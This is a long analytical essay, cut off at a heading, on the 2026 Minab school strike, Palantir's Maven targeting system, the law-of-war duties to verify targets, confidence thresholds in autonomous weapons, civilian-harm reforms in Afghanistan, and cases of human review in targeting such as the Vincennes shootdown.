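Palantir's Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main targeting software. It combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It can suggest targets and help staff compare ways of hitting them, including the fuel and munitions each would need. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. During the opening strikes, Maven also used Anthropic's language model, Claude, to scan and summarise documents.

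The first accounts mostly attributed the error to people rather than software. Officials told The New York Times in March that investigators had looked into AI models and other data-processing programs, but that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. They thought it was a common kind of human error in wartime. Albergotti blamed the people who build and maintain target lists. AI mostly helped the military with unknown or moving targets, and the compound in Minab was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years. Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have found the school.

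Bloomberg's investigation in September attributed a larger role to Maven. Its sources, who had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review, agreed that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC site. But they said Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted the system's recommendations too much. Work on proposed target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts now took minutes. According to Erfan's summary, some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts like those Defense One (2026) describes.

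Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data "nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim may describe the company's contract accurately, but it doesn't address whether staff trusted Maven to catch old data. If they did, and Palantir thought this was someone else's job, nobody was checking for it.

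The accounts from March and September are compatible with the same main cause, a wrong label that was in the records before Maven used them. According to Bloomberg, the software passed the label on. The accounts differ on whether people would have caught the error without Maven. That is hard to judge, since reviewers had missed it for years, but the software made it possible to assemble a very long list very quickly. Bloomberg's sources describe what looks like automation bias compounding an old clerical error.

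Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have found the school is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the AI system the military had on the first day of the war recommended the school as a target. AI could have made the comparison if somebody had set it up to do so.

Claude's role in Maven and Maven's accuracy are also easy to get wrong. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times gives a narrower and more careful description, reporting that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. On accuracy, Air Force Times quotes Pentagon figures, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and they measure image recognition, whereas the school's military label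 came from a database.

CNN's account and Bloomberg's are harder to reconcile. CNN's sources say the target-development platform warned that intelligence was old, while Bloomberg's say staff expected Maven to flag problems at Minab, but it didn't. Neither account, as summarised, establishes whether these were the same system. One possible explanation is that commanders saw a general warning about the age of many records but nothing specific about this one. A commander can see from a file's date that it needs checking, but not whether a naval building is still in naval use or is now full of children.

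No report suggests that software launched the attack by itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying in March that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". He was speaking about AI in general, and his command declined to comment on the school during the investigation. In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision on Minab, but the Pentagon has released nothing that would confirm the details.

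### What would have saved the school

The Minab strike strongly supports putting information quality first. An analyst had noted seven years earlier that the building was a school, and anyone could find this on the internet. Military experts told Albergotti that the building would have come off the target list if the military had identified it as a school. No officer would then have needed to catch the error on the first day of a war. Analysts had reviewed the building repeatedly, military lawyers had access to the list, and commanders approved the strikes, but this human oversight did not prevent the mistake.

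The warnings that CNN reported complicate this argument. The commanders lacked the right fact, but if the sources are correct, they knew that many of their facts were old and went ahead. A force could spend heavily on its databases and still get this result if commanders are allowed to dismiss warnings whenever they are in a hurry. Horowitz and Scharre also require sufficient information for meaningful human control, and somebody who knows that a file is years out of date and hasn't asked for a new one probably doesn't have it. Although a human made the decision at Minab, that person may not have had meaningful control over it.

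Correcting the record still seems more dependable than heeding the warnings. A correction in 2019 would have protected the school under every later plan and commander. Heeding the warnings in 2026 would have worked only if analysts had then reached this building among a thousand or more and read the new image correctly. But the 2019 correction depended on an analyst happening to notice the site. Buildings that no analyst has noticed are protected only if a commander refuses to strike on old information or a rule forbids it.

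### What the Pentagon has not released

By 5 March, an initial military inquiry had already found American forces likely responsible for the school strike, according to a Reuters report cited in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). A formal investigation followed, and investigators planned to interview everyone from the strike's planners to those who carried it out, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon assigned the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version of the findings in April.

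Central Command has held the report since then. Cooper told lawmakers on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). A US official told Cohen that the delay was for further investigation, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Cooper has testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the government had not formally accepted responsibility as of September.

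The military also left out a standard review. After a notable strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. The first two, which covered basic questions such as whether the missiles had hit the intended target, were complete within a week. In the third, DIA analysts usually go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened, but nobody had ordered this stage by early July. One of Cohen's sources linked this to an episode a year earlier, when a DIA review contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the agency's director later lost his job. The US official said instead that the independent investigation replaced the third stage and that the two could not run together. The first source said they could.

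Whatever the reason, the secrecy may have done practical harm. Cohen's sources say that Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with people involved in the strike, although commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes. If so, useful knowledge about targeting errors again failed to reach the people choosing targets, as in 2019.

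Kaine asked the Pentagon in July how analysts can report doubts about a target, what happens after they do, and why the school stayed on the list. Representative Jason Crow asked in October for a date for the report's public release. Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials instead planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, which Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covers. EconoTimes reported that the Pentagon had not announced a release date as of 23 October.

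The public therefore doesn't know whether the DIA had newer information than it sent, which officer should have checked the record, whether anyone began vetting, or what Maven displayed about the site. If Maven showed a warning that somebody dismissed, the case for stronger human review improves. If it showed a clean record, the fault lies with the database and with staff who misunderstood what the software checked.

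### The repairs of September 2026

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag anomalies and inconsistencies. It also helps analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Palantir described the new function as a search for factors that would disqualify a target, including errors "that human review missed".

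This is close to the check that some staff reportedly thought Maven was already doing. Erfan treats the update as a sign that Palantir fixed the gap that contributed to the strike. That may be true, but companies often add a safety feature after an accident whether or not its absence caused it. The update does show that Palantir and the military thought such a check was technically possible within a few months.

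The military has also added more open-source intelligence, which is information anyone can obtain, such as websites, maps and commercial satellite images. This alone might have been enough to identify the school at Minab. Some targeting experts had suggested automatically comparing target records with services like Google Maps and referring any mismatch to a person. An outdoor play area at the school was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. A play area could also belong to housing on a base, so the school's website would have been stronger evidence.

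Public information has limits, though. Many small clinics and shelters have no website, a map may be as old as the military's own file, and an enemy could register a false school at the address of a barracks. A search that finds no school doesn't prove that there isn't one, so open sources are a better reason to recheck a target than to strike it.

Central Command has strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. This addresses the old contingency plan that dolos suspects was the source of the error. The new procedures will work only if commanders can't bypass them as easily as they reportedly bypassed the warnings in February, and it is unclear from the published descriptions whether they can. Central Command and Palantir appear to have released no figures on how many wrong records the new checks have found, or how often they raise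 false alarms. If most flags are false, busy staff may learn to dismiss them.

Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative intelligence databases, and Pentagon officials stress that it does not select or remove targets by itself. Much of the reason is probably that the DIA owns MIDB and its successor, and its analysts decide what the official record contains, while commands use Maven to work with that record and other data. This arrangement is sensible because software that could rewrite the database could also mislabel a school as a barracks, and the mistake would then reach every command that relies on the record.

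The drawback is that a person still has to make each correction. Suppose Maven flags a building because a new image shows a playground. An analyst at Central Command agrees, and the command drops the building from its target list. MIDB still lists it as a naval facility until a DIA analyst changes the entry. Another headquarters that starts from MIDB, or the same headquarters with a new plan two years later, could put the building back on a list. The 2019 note failed in the same way because the tool that held it wasn't connected to the official database. Some defense officials and outside experts told Bloomberg that they still worry about deadly errors from outdated intelligence, even with much better AI.

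## Checking the target and the weapon before an attack

The law of war requires anyone planning an attack to check that the target is military, so the planners of the Minab strike were not allowed to simply trust the record they started from, which was wrong. Van Benthem bases the case for putting information first on this duty and three related ones. All four are older than military AI and appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but lawyers widely regard its rules on choosing and checking targets as customary law, which binds every state.

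### Four duties that form a loop

Van Benthem's argument follows a weapon from its development to its use and back again:

1. Before a state adopts a new weapon, Article 36 requires it to work out whether using the weapon would break international law. Reviewers can't do this without knowing how the weapon is likely to perform. Bulgaria has argued that they should also check AI weapons for bias, and that they may need to repeat the review if a weapon keeps learning in the field.
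2. Before an attack, Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on it to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
3. The commander then attacks or holds fire. Article 51 bans attacks on civilians. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a lawful weapon in a place where nobody can direct it at a specific military target. Whether a commander has respected these bans depends largely on the information that was available from the earlier steps.
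4. The attack shows how the weapon behaves in practice, and this may call for a new review or for extra checks next time.

Suppose a force releases drones to hunt for rocket launchers after tests in open country found few errors. In the first week, the drones mistake two irrigation machines for launchers and destroy them. A commander who sends the same drones over farmland in the second week has much less of an excuse, because the force now knows they can make this mistake.

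The loop matters because the law judges a warring party's decisions by the information reasonably available at the time, rather than holding it responsible for every civilian it kills. Van Benthem points out that calling a strike an accident therefore has no legal effect, either as an excuse or as an admission. Whether an unintended engagement is lawful often depends on what the attacker knew or ought to have known.

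### How much checking is enough

Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) explains that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. There is therefore no fixed list of checks. A headquarters with a month to prepare and access to satellites has to do far more than soldiers under fire, who may have a few seconds and a pair of binoculars.

Rank also affects how much an attacker can check, since a senior commander can order new satellite pictures of a whole province and a platoon leader can't. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, cites commentators who conclude that the duty to gather information can run up to the highest levels of command. In its report on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign, cited by Völkerrechtsblog, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar view that commanders must set up an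 effective intelligence system and make sure their forces use the available technical means to identify targets. A headquarters that could have repaired its database would therefore struggle to defend a mistaken strike by blaming the database.

Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is unsure whether the enemy is using a school, a house or another normally civilian object for military purposes must presume that it is not. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, as revised in 2023, describes a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

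Both versions of the presumption have the same weakness. An officer who reads "naval facility" in an official record may feel no doubt, and the record is also information that indicates a military objective. The presumption works well when the evidence is mixed or missing, but it gives little protection to a building whose official label is clear but outdated.

Lawyers also disagree about how careless an attacker must be to break the ban on attacking civilians. Imagine three officers who each order a strike on a building that turns out to be a school:

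- Officer A has read conflicting reports about the building and strikes anyway.
- Officer B has no doubts, but only because nobody looked at a recent picture that was easy to get and showed a playground.
- Officer C checked every source within reach, but the pupils had moved in the night before.

Under a recklessness standard, only Officer A breaks the ban, because only A was aware of the risk. Under a negligence standard, Officer B breaks it as well, because B should have had doubts. Officer C doesn't break it under either standard. Van Benthem calls these the narrow and the broad interpretations of the ban.

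The recklessness standard creates a bad incentive, since an officer who avoids checking the target will have fewer doubts. But Officer B probably violated Article 57 anyway by failing to make a feasible check. The choice of standard therefore matters more for how serious the violation was than for whether B's strike was lawful.

### A theatre marked "children"

In 2022 Russia bombed a theatre in Mariupol, Ukraine, although people had written "children" in Russian at its front and back entrances. Van Benthem asks what would have to happen for an autonomous weapon to spare such a building.

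The weapon must first detect the writing. A camera might capture it from the right angle, but a radar would probably miss it. The software must then interpret the word by connecting it with people inside the building and assessing whether the enemy painted it as a trick. The weapon may attack only if its level of certainty meets the confidence threshold. Below that threshold, it needs a way to get more information, such as another pass or a message to an operator, or it must break off.

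A pilot could answer the same questions on the spot, but for an autonomous weapon, somebody has to answer most of them in advance, without knowing that this theatre or this sign exists. Van Benthem concludes that whether the party attacked a civilian object will depend on the standards programmed into the weapon.

A confidence threshold is easy to misunderstand. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of software that reports with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank. The score reflects how closely the vehicle matches the tanks in the software's training data, not necessarily the chance that an attack would hit a tank, and still less the chance that the attack would be lawful. Software could identify a large public building with 99% confidence without any information about who is inside.

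Even a well-tested threshold gives very different results in different places. Suppose that at its normal setting a weapon recognises 95% of military trucks and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for them. At a stricter setting it recognises only 70% of military trucks, but it mistakes just 0.1% of civilian vehicles. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any such system:

| Place and setting | Military trucks present | Civilian vehicles present | Military trucks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked |
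|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, normal setting | 20 | 20 | 19 | Fewer than 1 |
| Town, normal setting | 20 | 1,000 | 19 | 20 |
| Town, strict setting | 20 | 1,000 | 14 | 1 |
| Town, normal setting plus a second, independent sensor that must agree | 20 | 1,000 | 18 | Fewer than 1 |

In the town, about half of the vehicles that the weapon attacks at its normal setting are civilian, although its error rates are the same as in the desert. At the strict setting, it attacks 19 fewer civilian vehicles but also five fewer military trucks. Additional Protocol I sets no percentage for this trade-off, and van Benthem doesn't propose one. A force that badly wants to hit the trucks could set a low threshold and still claim that its weapon had one.

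The last row suggests that a second check can help more than a stricter setting. The ICRC wants users to be able to compare a system's output with another source, and thinks that relying on a single output is unlikely to satisfy the legal duty to assess the available information. But the gain in the table depends on the two sensors making unrelated mistakes. Two programs trained on the same pictures may both mistake the same farm lorry for an army truck.

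### What a force must know about the weapon

Nobody looks at each target after the release of an autonomous weapon, so the force has to do its checking beforehand. Van Benthem lists expected margins of error and the warning signs of a malfunction among the facts it needs. In practice a commander would need at least three things:

- *Error rates for the place in question.* As the example of the town shows, a rate measured in the desert can be badly misleading elsewhere.
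- *Warning signs.* Operators should know what a malfunction looks like and what they can still do about it.
- *Limits of area and time.* If scouts saw no civilians on a road at dawn, that may justify releasing a weapon there for an hour. It says little about the afternoon, when people drive home from the market.

CNA proposes starting with missions in which civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as underwater warfare and air defence, and learning from these before trying harder ones. This would let a force measure real error rates where mistakes are least likely to kill civilians. But good results at sea would be weak evidence of how a system would perform in a town.

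The ICRC warns that machine-learning systems can fail in ways that no test could anticipate, and that one error can spread through every later step. CNA expects traditional test methods to work poorly for weapons that change over time. A force can therefore trust the error rates measured in testing mainly when conditions are close to those of the tests, which is another reason to limit where and for how long it uses the weapon.

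*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics misunderstand the law when they object that autonomous weapons cannot reliably distinguish civilians from lawful targets. Van Benthem would accept part of this. Legal duties bind the warring party, not the weapon, so what matters is whether the party can obey the law when it uses a particular weapon in a particular place. A torpedo that can't distinguish a sailor from a fisherman might still be lawful where there are no fishing boats. But a force can use this defence only if it knows its weapon's limits and who is in the area.

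Good reviews also make it easier to hold people responsible. The law leaves open whether a commander breaks the ban on indiscriminate attacks by using an unsuitable weapon, or only by doing so knowingly. A commander who used a weapon in towns after a review had warned against it could hardly claim ignorance, but that claim would be much more believable if there had been no review.

Targeting software may escape review under Article 36, which covers weapons, means and methods of warfare, because lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system is any of these. If it isn't, a program like Maven could influence thousands of strikes without the kind of legal review a new rifle gets. Völkerrechtsblog proposes to close this gap through Article 57, under which commanders would have to verify the reliability of the system as well as the status of the target whenever AI helps to choose it.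 That seems a modest extension, since a careful commander would already want to know how often a human informant had been wrong.

### What changed in Afghanistan

These legal arguments establish that forces must gather information, but they don't show that gathering it prevents wrong strikes. Some of the best evidence on whether it does comes from Afghanistan. New rules in 2005, 2007 and 2008 had failed to stop incidents that killed civilians, and in May 2009 an incident at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 by the American estimate. General Stanley McChrystal then took command of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in the country, and changed how it planned operations.

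CNA describes several of the changes. Forces put more effort into studying patterns of life, watching a place to learn what was normal there, so they were less likely to mistake ordinary activity for a threat. Planners looked for tactical alternatives, such as putting snipers in key positions beforehand so that a unit in trouble would have less need of artillery or bombs. They also made important decisions earlier in the process. These measures did not end misidentification, since the Uruzgan and Kunar strikes both came later.

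Civilian deaths attributed to pro-government forces, meaning foreign and Afghan troops together, fell after the changes. UNAMA, the UN mission in Afghanistan, put the number at 828 in 2008. Its *Afghanistan Annual Report on Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict, 2009* gives 596 for 2009 and credits measures taken by the international forces for the decline. PeaceWomen's *Afghanistan Annual Report on the Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* gives 440 for 2010, and ReliefWeb gives 410 for 2011.

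The figures for air attacks are more informative, because they can be compared with the amount of bombing. Kolenda, Reid and colleagues (2016), in *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm*, give 552 deaths from the air in 2008 and these figures for later years:

| Year | Civilian deaths from air attacks | Flights that released a weapon | Such flights per civilian death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 359 | 2,050 | 5.7 |
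| 2010 | 171 | 2,517 | 14.7 |
| 2011 | 187 | 2,678 | 14.3 |
| 2012 | 126 | 1,975 | 15.7 |
| 2013 | 118 | 1,407 | 11.9 |
| 2014 | 104 | 1,136 | 10.9 |

Between 2009 and 2010, deaths halved while flights that released a weapon rose by almost a quarter. The number of these flights per death then stayed about the same for two years before falling. Nearly all of the reduction in deaths per flight therefore came in a single year, which looks more like the effect of new rules and habits than of gradually improving intelligence.

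### Did the changes cost anything?

CNA reports "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness" and no increase in friendly casualties. In 2013, the U.S. Department of Defense had published the same conclusion in almost the same words, but Lewis wrote both studies, so they amount to one source. Neither study presents the analysis behind the claim.

Kolenda and colleagues report that the rate at which American troops died in ground fighting was 7% lower in 2012 than in 2006, before ISAF issued its first directive on civilian harm. The rate had first risen by 19% to a peak in 2010, which they attribute to newly arrived units fighting their way into Taliban strongholds. This is plausible, but the peak came soon after McChrystal's changes, so the figures can't rule out that the changes contributed to some of the deaths. Kolenda also helped design the reforms, so he is not a neutral judge of them.

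Kolenda and colleagues cite a steep increase in raids and air support as evidence that the rules did not overly restrict soldiers. The increase shows that troops stayed active, but not that their operations succeeded.

Some commanders had added their own restrictions to McChrystal's, which delayed requests for strikes as they went up the chain of command. General David Petraeus, who took over in July 2010, forbade these additions. He also required troops to verify that no civilians were present before most strikes, except in self-defence or on pre-planned targets. Kolenda and colleagues write that the civilian casualties caused by ISAF continued to fall, although their own table shows civilian deaths from air operations rising slightly in 2011. Losses did not return to their 2009 level after Petraeus removed layers of approval and demanded better information. This favours information over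 human control as a safeguard, but the evidence is weak because so much else was changing.

### Other explanations for the fall

Restrictions on weapons probably saved many lives, because a force that drops fewer bombs on houses will kill fewer families even if it knows no more about who lives in them. McChrystal limited air and artillery strikes on homes, and *Minimizing civilian harm in populated areas* (2017) describes ISAF directives that restricted certain air-delivered weapons.

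ISAF also had more people and equipment. Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, report that McChrystal asked for 40,000 additional troops in 2009. The numbers of intelligence analysts and surveillance aircraft also grew. This growth supports the view that information protects civilians, but it also means a force can't expect the same results from new procedures alone.

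Some of the harm may have shifted to night raids, where civilian deaths were counted less completely. Night raids increased fivefold between February 2009 and December 2010. The UN attributed only 30 civilian deaths to them in the first half of 2011, but officials of an independent Afghan commission told Common Dreams that this figure reflected a very small fraction of the raids in which civilians had died. If raids replaced some air strikes, the true fall in civilian deaths was smaller than the official one.

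The widely quoted fall in the share of civilian deaths caused by pro-government forces in Afghanistan, from 39% in 2008 to 9% in 2012, exaggerates the improvement. The share fell partly because insurgents were killing more people, including 14% more in 2011 than in 2010. Foreign troops were also handing over some of the fighting to Afghan forces. Clark's *Talks Have Not Stopped Killing of Afghan Civilians* notes that the Afghan forces' share of pro-government killings rose steeply in 2011. In 2012 the whole war became less deadly for civilians, and Clark's *Fewer Deaths, But…* lists declines in deaths from suicide attacks, ground fighting and air strikes.

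These later trends can't easily explain why deaths from airstrikes halved in 2010 while bombing increased. McChrystal's reforms probably caused much of that drop, but the figures don't show how much was due to better knowledge of targets and how much to greater reluctance to bomb them.

Careful checks may also have less military value in other wars. Felter and Shapiro argue that protecting civilians in Afghanistan had military value because ISAF needed the population's support and information. In a war between states, killing civilians does little to stop an army from winning, so careful checks may slow commanders down without any military benefit.

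### The law applied to Minab

According to most published legal opinions, the strike on the school probably broke the law. More than 100 US-based international law experts reached that conclusion in a joint statement in April, which Kumar quotes. Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, writes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) that the strike appears to have breached the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* treats the failure to verify the target as a separate violation. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), concluded that the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

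The American position is more lenient. Under the *Law of War Manual*, mistakes alone do not breach the duty to take precautions, and a reasonable belief held in good faith can make an attack lawful. But a belief is hard to call reasonable if nobody made an easy check. Both positions therefore raise much the same question about what the planners did before the attack.

There is a strong case that the planners could feasibly have checked the target, because the school was a fixed site that anyone could identify from public sources. Boothby adds that a long military build-up had given planners "every incentive and opportunity" to choose the first day's targets with great care. Boothby also considers placing a school beside a military compound a clear breach of Iran's duty to keep civilians away from such dangers, but that doesn't release an attacker from checking the target.

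Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, worry that fast targeting will change which checks count as feasible. They report that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If checking each one took only ten minutes, about 167 people would have to be working at the same time. A force without those people could argue that the checks were not feasible. This argument is reasonable for a ship under missile attack, but it would be a poor defence for Minab, where the attackers chose both the day and the number of targets. The danger is that lawyers will come to accept this pace because every modern force works at it.

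The law judges people by the information reasonably available to them. The analyst's note from 2019 was available to the American military, but perhaps not to the officer who approved the strike. If only that officer's knowledge counts, badly connected databases protect commanders from blame. Boothby's questions for the inquiry would help, since they include which sources planners left out, why, and whether any doubts reached the people who decided.

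The Defense Intelligence Agency may also have known about the weakness. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former analyst at the agency who says that internal rules required a new review of each developed target every three to five years. The analyst says staff repeatedly warned their superiors that records had gone years without one.

Confidence scores seem to have played little part at Minab, because the wrong label came from a database. But accepting a record of any age also sets a low threshold for evidence, even if nobody states it as a percentage. A strict age limit would have raised that threshold, but it would have protected the school only if each renewal required somebody to look at a new picture.

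Whether the strike was a war crime depends mainly on what individuals knew. Just Security argued in March that an error from an old database falls well short of the intent and knowledge required by the International Criminal Court's statute. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, replies that the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough, though the American military generally does not.

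Both wrote before CNN reported in July that commanders had approved strikes despite warnings about outdated intelligence. If that report is right, those commanders seem closer to Officer A than to Officer B. They could answer that the warnings covered many targets and gave no particular reason to suspect a school. But the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, whom Kumar quotes, thought a court could convict a person who shells a town while taking a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians, even if that person doesn't know which house the civilians are in.

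Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound, and that after the first the principal moved pupils to a prayer room, which the second then hit. The duty of care continues throughout an attack, so investigators need to establish whether anyone could have reassessed the target between strikes. If the missiles flew to coordinates fixed before launch, they resembled an autonomous weapon in that the last useful check had to come before anyone fired.

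Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge than a war crime. Prosecutors would have to prove that a service member had a duty to check, knew or should have known of that duty, and neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. They would still have to connect the failure to a particular person, which may be difficult because so many people handled the same record over ten years.

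## Setting up human review that can catch an error

Many people handled the record on the school in Minab over the years, and none of them got it corrected. In other cases, people have stopped attacks on the wrong target, once with three seconds to spare. Whether human review worked in these cases depended mostly on what the reviewers could see and what they were able to do about it.

### What a person can add

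On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, two American F-15E jets set out to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. The air operations centre had supplied the coordinates, and a crew member steered the missile using the picture from a sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the crew member steered the missile into an empty field. The recording later showed an Orthodox church, but no one could positively identify a radar.

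Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses this episode to separate three jobs people do in an attack. The crew guided the weapon, judged whether the target was worth the harm, and stood ready to abort if something was wrong. Scharre expects machines to take over much of the guiding, often with better accuracy. He thinks the other two are far harder to automate because they require moral judgment that somebody is answerable for and the flexibility to handle events nobody planned for.

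The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov showed this flexibility in September 1983, when a new warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov knew roughly how a nuclear war would begin, which was not part of the warning data, and he thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense. He reported a malfunction, and he was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

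Scharre's main argument is that human approval can limit how far a single fault spreads. Suppose a software error makes a drone attack a civilian lorry every two minutes. If the drone needs approval for each attack, somebody may notice after the first lorry and stop the drone. If it works alone and nobody hears from it for an hour, it could hit thirty. Other drones with the same software could make the same mistake on the same day. Scharre compares the person approving attacks to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast.

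This argument holds even if people are worse than machines at recognising targets, since it depends only on somebody being able to interrupt. But interrupting does little to protect the first lorry, and the argument also assumes that somebody finds out about the mistake. A crew that destroys a family's house but believes it hit a barracks has no reason to pause before the next attack.

### What a reviewer needs

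Most proposals for meaningful human control follow three conditions that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control set out in 2014, according to Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. They are the first three in this list, and the cases in this section suggest adding the other two:

- *Awareness.* The reviewer understands what is happening around the target and what the machine is doing.
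- *Time.* The reviewer has long enough to think about the target.
- *A means to intervene.* The reviewer can stop the attack before it does harm.
- *Separate evidence.* At least one of the reviewer's sources does not depend on the machine under review.
- *Authority to refuse.* The reviewer can say no, and others will act on it.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, reach similar conclusions about human oversight of AI in general, including in medicine. An overseer must understand enough to recognise when to step in and have enough control to do so. They warn against giving people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". They also judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, and by that standard a signature on a strike order means little by itself.

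Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight of single outputs from oversight of the whole system. In targeting, an officer who approves a strike oversees a single output and has minutes at best to do so. A team that studies a month of strikes and then changes the software, training or staffing oversees the whole system. The team can take weeks, but its work comes too late for people the force has already hit.

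A reviewer may lack a fact, misread it, or fail to notice it even though it is on the screen. In the last case, a better display or fewer distractions would help more than extra data.

### Correct data and a false belief on the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers held the right data, but accounts of what they displayed conflict. Crootof writes that the Aegis combat system had labelled the airliner a fighter. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification.

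The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), supports neither version. It found that Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type and that the crew supplied the label "F-14". A sailor had seen a military identification code on a separate device, which did not follow the aircraft automatically and may still have been pointing at the airport, where a military plane could have sent the code. Aegis itself recorded only a kind of code that airliners use, although military aircraft could send it too.

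The crew also came to believe the plane was diving at them. It was climbing and had reached nearly 13,000 feet when the ship launched its missiles, but several people remembered it at about 7,800 feet.

The correct altitude was available on small read-outs at the crew's consoles, but it was easy to overlook. The four large screens could not show altitude in real time, and the captain was concentrating on a gun battle with Iranian boats. The officer who advised him on air threats had a read-out directly in front of him but did not check it before passing on colleagues' reports of a dive. He said he "had no reason to doubt" those colleagues.

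The sailor who most insistently reported the dive had the correct figures on his own console. Medical experts who assisted the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure of an attack rejects data that don't fit.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy historian's account, gives a more mechanical explanation. The computer had changed Flight 655's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to an American jet that was descending far away. When the captain asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of Flight 655. *The Vicennes incident* examines the same possibility.

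The official timeline only partly fits this explanation. The aircraft then assigned number 4474 was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that some of the crew reported, while Flight 655 was flying at about 380. But the aircraft with that number was at 11,900 feet, and its number seems to have dropped out of the system shortly before the main reports of a dive. Whichever explanation is right, a glance at the read-out for the approaching plane should have exposed the error.

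There was very little time for that glance. The captain made his decision less than four minutes after first hearing that the plane might be a threat. General George Crist, then the head of Central Command, thought the captain really had less than a minute to decide. The ship's own actions were partly the cause of this time pressure, since Cox notes that it had chased the boats into Iranian waters against standing orders.

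Senior officers disagreed about whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the plane had not answered repeated warnings and could have attacked even from 13,000 feet.

The commander of the American task force was one of two officers outside the ship who might have caught the mistake. He told the *Vincennes* to warn the aircraft first, then agreed to the shot. He had no time to verify the ship's report, so his approval added no new information.

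The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, was in a much better position because his own radar showed the plane climbing. He correctly concluded that it was not a threat. According to Cox, he took it for an airliner but didn't say so because he assumed that the more advanced *Vincennes* had better information. Nobody asked him, so his assessment made no difference.

The false report reached Washington. Crowe first told the public that the plane had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts. After the inquiry, the Pentagon promised to modify the displays on its Aegis ships, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

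Judging by the official findings, the crew of the *Vincennes* mainly placed too much trust in each other. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's data alone. Neither Heller's nor Puscas's account fits these findings well. Heller treats the incident as a case of too little trust in a machine, while Puscas blames too much trust for part of the error.

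### The Patriot shootdowns

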